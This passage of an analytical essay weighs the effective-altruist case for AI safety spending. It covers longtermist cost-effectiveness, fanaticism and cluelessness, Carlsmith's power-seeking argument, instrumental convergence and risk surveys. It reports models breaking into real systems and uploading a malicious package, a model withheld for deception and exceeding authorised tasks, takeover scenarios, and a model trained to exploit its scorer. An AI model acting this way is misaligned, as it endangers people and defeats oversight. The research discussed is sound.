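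| Estimate | Published figure | With 20% risk per century | With 1% | With 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, Earth only | 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹² |
| Greaves and MacAskill, Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 10¹³ |
| Greaves and MacAskill, solar system | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 10²¹ | 10²² |
| Greaves and MacAskill, Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |

At 20%, the Earth-only estimates fall by three to six orders of magnitude, and the Milky Way estimate falls by ten. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog replies in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025) that the real loss is much smaller. He gives a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that humanity would survive long enough to achieve it after escaping one catastrophe. Together these reduce the published figures by two orders of magnitude, which leaves the Milky Way estimate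 at 10³⁴.

Both calculations are sound, and they differ because of the same dispute about the time of perils. The reply is weaker for the smaller estimates. Losing two orders of magnitude matters little to someone who starts with 10³⁶ lives, but someone who starts with 10¹⁴ and has several other doubts could end up with a number too small to support the argument. Thorstad tries to raise enough separate doubts for this to happen.

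His remaining correction concerns population. MacAskill pictured the future as five million stick figures, each standing for ten billion people, which assumes that the population stays at about ten billion for 500 million years. Most demographers expect it to peak this century and then shrink. The average woman had more than five children in 1965 and now has about 2.3, and in many countries the average is already below two. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears calculated how many people would ever be born if the world average settled at 1.66. Their answer was 20 to 30 billion, or two to three stick figures, six orders of magnitude below MacAskill's number.

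This would also change how extinction compares with lesser disasters. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2025) conclude that in standard population models it is not. In such models, a war or famine in the coming decades could make every later generation smaller. Thorstad reports that the resulting loss of future lives could be within one or two orders of magnitude of the loss from extinction.

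One objection is that groups with large families will eventually make up most of the population. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling in those groups too, and that children often don't share their parents' views on family size. Another objection is that technology will make children easier to raise. But birth rates fell even as washing machines and disposable nappies made raising them easier.

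These replies are reasonable for the next century or two, but they are weak grounds for predicting how people will behave over the next ten thousand years. Even a 1% chance that the decline reverses and MacAskill's number is right would restore about four of the six lost orders of magnitude. The projections also leave out digital minds, and Thorstad himself notes that software designed to value expansion might multiply far more readily than people do.

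Greaves and MacAskill calculated that AI safety work costs $1 per life saved if there are 10¹⁴ future lives. If there are only 4 × 10¹⁰ because every century carries a 20% risk, the cost rises to $2,500. If there are 3 × 10¹⁰ because people have fewer children, it rises to about $3,300. Saving a life with bednets costs $4,000, so either correction alone removes nearly all of AI safety's advantage, provided that the risk from AI is as low as the 0.1% they assumed.

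### Should tiny probabilities decide?

The larger estimates raise a different worry. In one thought experiment, a stranger stops you in the street and asks for your wallet. In return, he promises to use magic powers to give a trillion trillion people long and happy lives. You are almost sure he is lying, but if you think there is one chance in a billion billion that he is telling the truth, his offer is worth a million lives in expectation. If you think the chance is lower, he can promise more. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

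Philosophers call the view that one should hand the stranger the wallet "fanaticism". On this view, for any sure benefit, however large, and any probability, however small, some prize is so great that the small chance of winning it is better than the sure benefit. Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on value must accept fanaticism. Many people take this as proof that maximising expected value is wrong.

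Hayden Wilkinson defended the view in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) by showing how hard it is to avoid. Given a sure benefit, it seems better to accept a very slightly lower chance of a vastly greater one, and better again to make the same kind of trade a second time. If each trade is an improvement, so is the whole series, and after enough trades the chance is tiny. Anyone who wants to avoid this conclusion must refuse one of the trades, and so accept that at some point a minute difference in probability outweighs any possible gain.

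Wilkinson found other problems with views that limit the value of extra good. On such a view, the value of extra good depends on how much good there has already been, so the ranking of two charities might depend on how well life went for people in ancient Egypt, whom neither charity can affect.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas illustrate the trade-offs in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. On your deathbed, you receive a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time, then for one that gives a hundred years with 99.9% of the previous chance, and so on. Every swap looks wise. But after 50,000 of them, your ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

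Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory must accept one of three unwelcome results:

- It can be right to give up any sure good for a minute chance of something enormous.
- It can be right to turn down an enormous gain in order to avoid a minute extra risk.
- A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

This is a problem for critics of fanaticism, but it doesn't show that fanaticism is true. Someone might reasonably find refusing the devil's last few thousand swaps less absurd than making them all.

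A simple way to resist the argument is to ignore any probability below some threshold. Thorstad lists several proposed thresholds: about one in 100,000 from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, one in a million from Émile Borel, and about one in two quadrillion from the philosopher Bradley Monton. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the chance of success in AI work is not small enough to ignore. They point out that nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride, which guards against a one-in-a-million chance of death. They estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety has at least one chance in 100,000 of averting a catastrophe.

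That reply works for a government or a large foundation. A donor who gives $1,000 has, at the same rate, one chance in a hundred billion of making the difference. But it would be odd to call each donation fanatical and the total sensible, just as it would be to say that no single voter has a reason to vote.

Thorstad replies that to reach the astronomical numbers, one has to multiply the chance of averting a catastrophe by the chance that the perils will end, that the population will grow enormously and that future lives will be good. The product can fall below even Monton's threshold. This is a fair objection to estimates such as 10²⁴ or 10³⁶ lives. It doesn't apply to the value of the people alive now or of the next few generations, because their existence doesn't depend on those assumptions.

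### Do the effects of what we do now fade away?

Most of what people do has little lasting effect. Laws lapse, governments fall, and someone else would have made the same discovery a few years later. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Christian Tarsney models how quickly effects would have to fade for longtermism to fail.

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. A health project gives people a certain 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The other project slightly raises the chance, by an amount p, that humanity survives the next thousand years. In Thorstad's version of the model, the expected value of the second project is

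p × ∫ (v_E + v_S × n(st)) e^(−rt) dt

The integral adds up value over all future years, t. Life on Earth is worth v_E a year, which Tarsney puts at six billion years of healthy life, and each settled star adds v_S, or 300 million. Humanity spreads at speed s, a tenth of the speed of light, so n(st) is the number of stars it has reached by year t. The last term, e^(−rt), is the chance that no event, such as a later extinction, has yet cancelled the project's effect. The yearly chance of such an event is r.

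Tarsney takes p to be about two in a hundred trillion. On these figures, the survival project does more good if r is below 0.0135% a year, or about 1.3% a century. Thorstad thinks settlers would spend a thousand years filling each new system before moving on, which lowers the limit on r to about 0.145% a century. If humanity never leaves the Earth, the same inputs give a limit of about one in 80 million a year.

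Nobody knows what r is, and averaging over the possibilities favours the survival project. The project's value grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/r, so at a tenth of Tarsney's limit it does about 10,000 times as much good as the health project. Someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance that r is that low, and that the project is otherwise worthless, should still expect it to do a hundred times as much good as the health project. But the chance that the money makes this difference is then two in ten quadrillion (1% of two in a hundred trillion), which is below Monton's threshold. Tarsney similarly concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends on minuscule probabilities.

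The result is very sensitive to p. Greaves and MacAskill's AI estimate implies that p is one in a hundred million for the same $1 million, half a million times Tarsney's figure. With that number, the survival project wins even if r is 20% a century and nobody ever settles another planet. The distant future matters much less to the comparison when the money is this much more likely to prevent a catastrophe.

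AI may also change how long effects last. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects events this century to settle about a third of the present uncertainty over how valuable the future will be, mostly through things other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The possible causes he lists include institutions that AI enforces and rulers who never die, whereas many past dictatorships ended when the dictator died of old age. MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen, but if it did, effects that once faded could become permanent.

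### Can anyone tell which effects are good?

An action's effects can be permanent but impossible to predict. If you stop to let someone cross the road, you delay the drivers behind you, and some of them will then conceive different children. One of those children's descendants could be a tyrant. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves argues that such cases mostly pose no problem for deciding what to do, because you have no more reason to expect a tyrant than a great doctor, and so the unknown effects cancel out in expectation.

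She is more worried by cases where there are reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. Bednets save children's lives, which may raise the population. It may also lower it, because parents who expect their children to survive often have fewer. A larger population could speed up growth or strain resources, and growth might bring dangerous technology sooner. These effects could outweigh the lives saved, and they don't simply cancel out, because there is separate evidence for each.

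Andreas Mogensen drew a stronger conclusion in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021). If the evidence supports a wide range of probabilities rather than one exact set, a cautious rule is to count one option as better than another only if it has the higher expected value across the whole range. Mogensen argues that under this rule we can't say that giving to the Against Malaria Foundation is better than giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children, because some reasonable probabilities favour each.

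Longtermists have often argued that focusing on preventing extinction avoids this problem, because the causes of extinction are fairly easy to identify and, if the future is worth having, averting them is good whatever else follows. Thorstad doubts this, because if published calculations omitted three factors that change the answer by several orders of magnitude, they have probably omitted others.

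The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni goes further in his work on unawareness. Calculating an expected value requires a list of possible outcomes, and he argues that nobody has anything like a full list for the far future. Many of the outcomes that matter most haven't occurred to anyone, and people can describe others only vaguely, so the problem is worse than not knowing the probabilities. He concludes that someone who wants to do the most good for everyone, across all of time, may have no grounds for preferring one course of action to another.

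This worry applies to AI safety in many ways. A new technique might prevent an AI takeover, or it might make AI more obedient to a dictator. It could also make products more reliable, bring in more investment and speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. It may have other effects that nobody has noticed yet.

Chappell replies that arguments of this kind prove too much. We can reasonably expect that whoever invented the paperclip increased the number of paperclips that will ever exist, even though we can't trace every consequence of the invention. A standard of evidence strict enough to rule out that expectation would also rule out almost every belief that people dispute, including beliefs about philosophy. This is a good answer to the claim that no long-term effect is predictable, but a weaker one to DiGiovanni, because predicting the number of paperclips is much easier than predicting whether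 more paperclips will make the world better.

Cluelessness about the far future isn't a reason to favour bednets over AI research either, because the far-future effects of bednets are at least as obscure. A donor who sets aside the unknown effects of one should do the same for the other, and can then compare the remaining effects.

### What changes if the danger is large and close?

Most of these calculations assume that the chance of catastrophe from AI is small. Many people who work on AI safety think the chance is several per cent or more, and that a catastrophe could come within a decade or two. Thorstad disagrees, and has written a separate paper criticising the argument that AI systems will seek power.

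Suppose the risk from AI this century is 5%, and the total risk is 20% in this and every later century. Suppose too that $1 billion removes 1% of the AI risk, as Greaves and MacAskill assumed. Spending it would raise the chance of surviving this century by one in 2,000. In the constant-risk model, survival is worth five centuries of human life, or 50 billion lives if each century has ten billion. The $1 billion would therefore save 25 million lives in expectation, at $40 each. Even if it removed only 0.1% of the AI risk, each life would cost $400, a tenth of what it costs to save a life with bednets.

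At this level of risk, the case no longer depends on the time of perils hypothesis. It doesn't depend on a vast future population either, because people alive today account for a large part of the value it counts. Thorstad allows that some efforts to reduce existential risk may be worth their cost for people alive now. His models still count against claims that such work is millions of times better than everything else.

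The charge of fanaticism also becomes much weaker. One chance in 2,000 of preventing a global catastrophe is above every threshold that Thorstad lists, and societies routinely pay to avoid much smaller risks. A donor could ignore every scenario involving galaxies or digital minds and still reach the same decision.

What the money achieves is still uncertain, and the answer could reverse if the research mostly helps companies build more powerful systems sooner. Nobody will ever check a forecast about the Milky Way, but people can check some of what the money achieves within a few years by seeing whether safety techniques work and how companies use them.

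DiGiovanni's objection still holds for anyone who wants to do what is best for all beings over all time, because nobody knows what effects preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would have in the year 20,000. But someone who mainly wants the people around them not to die can accept his whole argument and still have a strong reason to work on AI safety.

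## Why do they single out AI, and how high do they put the risk?

Most disasters leave survivors. A pandemic would probably miss some ships and remote islands, whereas a hostile AI system could search for the people who were left. The blogger Scott Alexander suggests in *The Extinction Tournament* that this may be why forecasters rate AI the most likely cause of literal extinction. Ord reached a similar ranking in *The Precipice*, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at one in ten, compared with one in thirty for engineered pandemics and one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change.

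The higher the risk from AI, the less the case for reducing it depends on the future being vast, so it matters how people estimate that risk.

### An argument in six steps

The best-known attempt to estimate the risk is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith split the argument into six premises so that critics could say which one they rejected.

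Humans control their environment far more than other species do, apparently because they plan, learn and cooperate so well. Carlsmith thinks that building agents much better at these things is playing with fire. He gives little weight to the popular comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans. Chimpanzees are far cleverer than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. They also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will have a lot of say in how AI systems turn out.

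His argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans, and those plans take account of the effects of gaining or losing power over people. In the table, "strategic agents" means systems with all three properties. The table gives his probability for each premise by 2070. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-range questions, to review the argument, and the last column gives their answers.

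| Premise | Carlsmith's probability, if the earlier premises hold | Running product | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategic agents become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth deploying | 40% | 21% | 58% |
| 4. Some of those in use seek power against human wishes and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
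| 5. The problem grows until almost everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith can multiply the probabilities because each one assumes that the premises above it are true. The 40% for premise 5, for example, is the chance of permanent disempowerment if AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage. That much damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina did, but still far short of permanent disempowerment.

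Premise 3 is the hardest to judge. Developers train a system until it scores well on behaviour they can measure, but they don't directly choose its objectives or understand them. However, Carlsmith expects testing to reveal many problems before release, and he thinks training hard against visible power-seeking might remove most of it.

Carlsmith asked readers to treat the numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He left Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that AI had a "double-digit" chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself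 might help to cause this.

Part of an increase in the risk estimate is easy to justify, because AI agents can now plan and carry out long tasks, including breaking into computer systems, and companies compete hard to build them. If premises 1 and 2 were certain, the estimates for the other four would give a risk of 9.9%.

The superforecasters put the whole chain of premises at 1%. (Multiplying their answers gives 0.2%, but group averages don't multiply neatly.) They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which together come to 42% on their figures and 21% on his, but they thought catastrophe was much less likely to follow. Given those three premises, he put the chance of existential catastrophe at 25%, while their answers imply 0.5%. They seem to have thought that people would build dangerous systems and then stop them in time.

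Some critics think that splitting the problem into premises this way makes the answer too low. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the product. The forecaster Eli Lifland adds, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, that Carlsmith asks how likely we are to run into a catastrophe, but could have asked how likely we are to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If reaching that state took three separate successes, each with an 80% chance, the chance of getting there would be only 51%. Carlsmith knew about the problem with extra premises and tried a version with three, which also gave about 5%. But he was used to his original numbers by then, so the check is weak evidence.

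### Why would an AI system seek power?

Carlsmith's argument relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals give an agent reasons to seek power. A system trying to cure cancer and one trying to run a profitable hotel chain would both do better with more money and computing power, and both would fail if someone switched them off. Both would therefore have reasons to seek power even without any hostility to people. In Bostrom's version of the thesis, some things raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

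Radioactive fallout is hard to clean up, but an AI system could also change its plans to counter people's efforts to contain it. This makes the danger different from that of an ordinary industrial accident.

In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and his colleagues proved a mathematical version of this argument. Their imaginary agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. At the start it can shut down for good or enter a room from which it can reach several other states. They showed that, for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of distributing them among the states favour staying on as favour shutting down, because the agent can reach more states by staying on. Suppose there is one shutdown state and nine others in which a patient agent could remain for ever. If the highest reward is equally likely to be in any of the ten, staying on is the best choice nine times out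 of ten.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of this shows that AI would cause a catastrophe. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Very few people want to rule the world. Supporting Carlsmith's conclusion requires showing that a wide range of AI agents would seek so much power that getting it would permanently disempower humanity.

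The case for existential risk has to show more than that AI systems will be misaligned, because a system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned. Training has gone wrong in real cases. One agent, rewarded for leaving no visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see them. Another learned to open chests with keys, then started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But these were very simple systems, and Thorstad thinks that models trained on almost all of human writing are much less likely to make such mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

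Thorstad also objects to the theorem. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those values were swapped, he would rob her, but that doesn't mean he narrowly escaped becoming a robber, because neither upbringing nor training assigns values at random. He then imagines replacing the shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. By the theorem's logic, most agents would then enter that network. So either the danger is very easy to fix, or counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will do.

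Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a related criticism in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He says the simple theory assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues a narrow goal, while his company's researchers keep finding that real models are psychologically much more complicated.

Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't show trained systems will probably seek power. His evidence from GPT-4o is much weaker than this argument. A person can explain why fraud is wrong and still commit it, and what a model writes about an imaginary case may not match what it does in the middle of a long task.

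The best reply to him is Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney agrees that the thesis may be of limited use for prediction, since without knowing an agent's goals we often can't say which of its options would give it more power. But he finds at least some truth in it, and concludes that it predicts better for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense. Someone who could take control of everything would have much less to lose by trying than a bank robber who has to worry about the police or a politician who needs allies, and could then use that control for almost any purpose. So we may learn little about the systems that matter most from the behaviour of weak systems or ordinary people.

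Tarsney's argument doesn't answer Thorstad's point about scruples. A decent person with a chance of absolute power might still turn it down. The risk then depends on whether training reliably produces something like decency, and we can't settle that by abstract reasoning about goals.

Carlsmith's argument also requires less than Thorstad demands of it. His fourth premise is that *some* systems in use will seek power, and companies may run millions of copies from many developers. If one system in a thousand lacked the right scruples, the scruples of the others wouldn't help much unless those systems could stop it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers who doubt that alignment will save us, also rely on instrumental convergence. They add that AI systems are likely to form goals that conflict with ours, and that alignment techniques have a poor record so far.

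### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think catastrophe is the default outcome. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, every human will die. They want an international ban on building it.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model's outputs score well, rather than writing goals into it, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the system will aim at. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced creatures who like sweet food and went on to invent sweeteners with no calories. Nobody could have predicted sweeteners from that selection process. They expect a superintelligence to have preferences at least as strange, and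 hardly any strange preferences are best satisfied by a world full of healthy, free human beings. They think the system would kill us because it had other uses for the Earth's energy and materials, or because we might build a rival to it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that humanity gets only one try. Engineers usually learn from failure, but humanity would have no chance to learn from the first failure of a system able to defeat everyone. Tests on weaker systems take place before an AI has that ability, under different conditions from the ones that matter. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a superintelligence would win, but they are sure it would, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict the moves.

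When Soares reviewed Carlsmith's report, he gave an 85% chance that strategic agents would arrive by 2070, a 95% chance that alignment would then prove too hard, and a 95% chance that catastrophe would follow. These multiply to 77%. Most of the other 23% was the chance that nobody would build the systems by 2070. Once they become possible, he put the risk at 90%, while Carlsmith's 2021 figures imply 8%. Soares expected governments and companies to respond so badly that they would fail even if alignment were only moderately hard.

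AI developers can look inside their systems, run tests and start again, which evolution couldn't do, so the comparison with evolution is only suggestive. The argument about having one try is harder to dismiss, though how much it matters depends on how suddenly systems become able to take over. If the change takes years, with many companies and governments watching, people will see smaller failures first and can learn from them. If AI systems do most of the research on their successors, the change may take only months. Even a gradual change wouldn't help if a dangerous system behaved well until it was sure of winning. These are good reasons to take a high probability seriously, but they don't justify 95%, because each of them could turn out either way.

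### What the surveys found

People in the field call their personal estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe their "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to calculate it. Surveys can only measure what various groups believe.

The most recent figures come from the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leading people in existential risk and AI safety. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with half between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

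The median respondent in the same survey gave an even chance of AGI by 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone had adopted it yet. Some said they would have named an earlier year if the definition had left out physical work, because they expected robots to lag behind. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to put the risk higher, but the relationship was weak (the correlation between forecast year and risk was −0.25).

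Older estimates make a useful comparison:

| Who | Year | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years | 10% |
| Superforecasters in a tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
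| Experts worried about AI | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, mostly superforecasters | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Summit attendees | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause, by 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |

The tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spent months forecasting and trying to change one another's minds. They also estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI disaster would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. Some answers were plainly careless. One participant recalled a forecaster who had estimated that fewer than 100 people will ever live.

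The figures for AI researchers come from a survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey, and *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk*, a compilation of estimates, reports the results. The answers depended heavily on the wording. The median estimate of the risk that AI would cause extinction or disempowerment was 5%, but it rose to 10% when the question specified a human inability to control AI, which is only one of the ways AI could cause either. Respondents put an even chance on machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, and on machines being able to do every occupation by 2116. People who had thought their answers through would not put these dates 69 years apart.

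Both surveys are now out of date. The median superforecaster in the tournament expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median AI expert in 2030. AI did so in 2025. This is a reason to discount both groups' timelines, especially the superforecasters'. It is a weaker reason to discount their estimates of extinction risk, because someone can be wrong about how fast AI improves and right that people will keep control of it.

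### Why are the numbers so far apart?

Estimates of AI risk depend a good deal on who is asked. Nearly everyone who goes to a summit on existential security, or builds a career in the field, already thinks the risk is high. People who expect AGI in a century, or whose main worry about AI is discrimination or surveillance, have less reason to attend. One invited researcher complained that the guests represented perhaps 30% of serious thinking about the subject. Carlsmith acknowledges a similar bias in himself. Most of the people he discusses AI with are friends and colleagues who share his concern, and he doubts that he can fully correct for it. Superforecasters have the opposite bias, toward low estimates, because they earned their reputations on questions that resolve within a year or two, where predicting little change is usually right.

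The groups also answered different questions. The summit's question covered every cause, and one attendee was thinking mainly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a large chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not even make the future bad. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that if AI took over, there would be about a 25% chance of literal extinction. Someone who agrees with him and puts the chance of a takeover at 35% should put the chance of extinction from that cause at about 9%. People quote both kinds of number as p(doom). Scott Alexander also conflates different outcomes when he writes that Ord's total of 16% is sixteen times the superforecasters' estimate, because only Ord's figure includes futures in which people survive without prospects.

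But definitions can't explain the gap between 20% and 0.12%, because both camps answered the same question. Those numbers come from *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, in which 22 people from the two camps discussed their disagreement for weeks. Their estimates hardly converged.

To find the source of such disagreements, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what. They rarely disagreed about present facts, and values weren't the main problem. For example, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun argued that countermeasures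 have always followed new technologies, and that everyone will have an AI assistant to block attacks by other AI systems. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would mean keeping enormously complex software free of errors for a century or more.

Which estimate is right greatly affects how much good spending on AI risk does. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk from AI. On that assumption, and counting only the eight billion people alive today, saving a life costs about $60 if the risk of everyone dying is 20%. If the risk is 0.12%, saving a life costs about $10,000, and bednets are better value.

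Averaging the two camps' estimates wouldn't settle the question, because the result would depend on how many people from each camp were invited. Based on the arguments, a probability between 1% and 25% for this century seems defensible. Going below 1% requires a lot of confidence that people will catch every serious failure of a technology nobody fully understands, and going far above 25% requires similar confidence that they won't.

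### What models did in 2026

Until recently, most evidence about misaligned AI came from toy systems like the tomato-watering agent, but in 2026 some came from the most capable models in the world.

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. In one case the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged the behaviour misaligned, finding that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

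This counts against part of Thorstad's argument. The models could surely have explained why breaking into a stranger's computer is wrong, but they did it anyway. The incident doesn't show instrumental convergence, however. The models were doing what the testers had asked, in the wrong place, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they wanted power for some further purpose. People had also told them, falsely, that none of it was real. A human security tester with the same instructions could have made the same mistake, though a careful one might have stopped to check.

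Later in September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

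Both sides can use this case. A leading company with the money and incentive to get alignment right still trained a model that it judged too misaligned to release, so greater capability doesn't automatically bring better behaviour. But the tests caught the problem, and the company gave up a product launch. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many failures in advance, as it did here. We can't learn from this case how many failures tests miss, because a model that recognised a test and behaved well until it ended would look just like a safe one.

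OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

How much these incidents should change an estimate of the risk depends on whether optimists expected them too. Carlsmith gives 40% to the premise that safe systems are much harder to build. If such incidents are twice as likely when the premise is true as when it is false, the odds go from 2 to 3 to 4 to 3, the 40% becomes 57%, and his original total rises from 5.1% to 7.3%. If optimists also expected plenty of reckless behaviour at this stage, as many did, the incidents are almost as likely either way and the estimate should barely change.

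This evidence bears least on the fifth premise, that failures will grow until people permanently lose control, to which Carlsmith gave 40% and the superforecasters 5%. The Claude models were far from able to disempower anyone, and Anthropic could investigate what they had done and publish it afterwards. Nobody can safely run a test in which a system has a real chance of taking over, so people will have to act on indirect evidence about that premise.

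## What alignment work do they support, and how is it meant to reduce the risk?

Many effective altruists who worry about AI support technical alignment research. For this research to prevent a catastrophe, researchers have to find a way AI systems could go wrong, someone has to develop a method that prevents or detects it, and companies have to use the method on their most capable systems. The method then has to stop a disaster that would otherwise have happened.

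### From a research result to a lower risk

Greaves and MacAskill assumed that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove 1% of the risk from AI. As an invented example of how that could happen, suppose a programme studies a failure that accounts for a fifth of the risk. It has a 30% chance of producing a method that works, companies have a 50% chance of adopting such a method, and adoption prevents a third of the catastrophes the failure would otherwise cause. The programme then removes 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 1/3 of the risk, or 1%. If the chance of adoption is only 5%, it removes 0.1%.

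Each step can fail. Researchers can study only the systems that exist now. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher interviewed in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026), thinks a model's good behaviour as a chatbot is very weak evidence of how it will behave when it works independently. A method that works on a small model can also fail on a large one.

Companies may reject a safety method that makes their products slower or more expensive. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, calls these drawbacks "safety taxes". In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), he compares them to the price of seat belts and airbags. Even if one company accepts them, a less careful one may still build a dangerous system.

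It's hardest to check whether the risk has fallen, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen, and a model that had learned to hide its lies would pass the same tests as an honest one.

### Reading models and supervising them

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to try to work out how it reaches its answers. They look for patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, then strengthen or weaken a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes. If this worked well enough, it could reveal a dangerous aim in a model that behaved perfectly in every test.

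For the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them its objective. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Interpretability was only part of the reason they succeeded, since searching the training data also helped. An objective that arose by accident might also be harder to find than one that researchers had planted.

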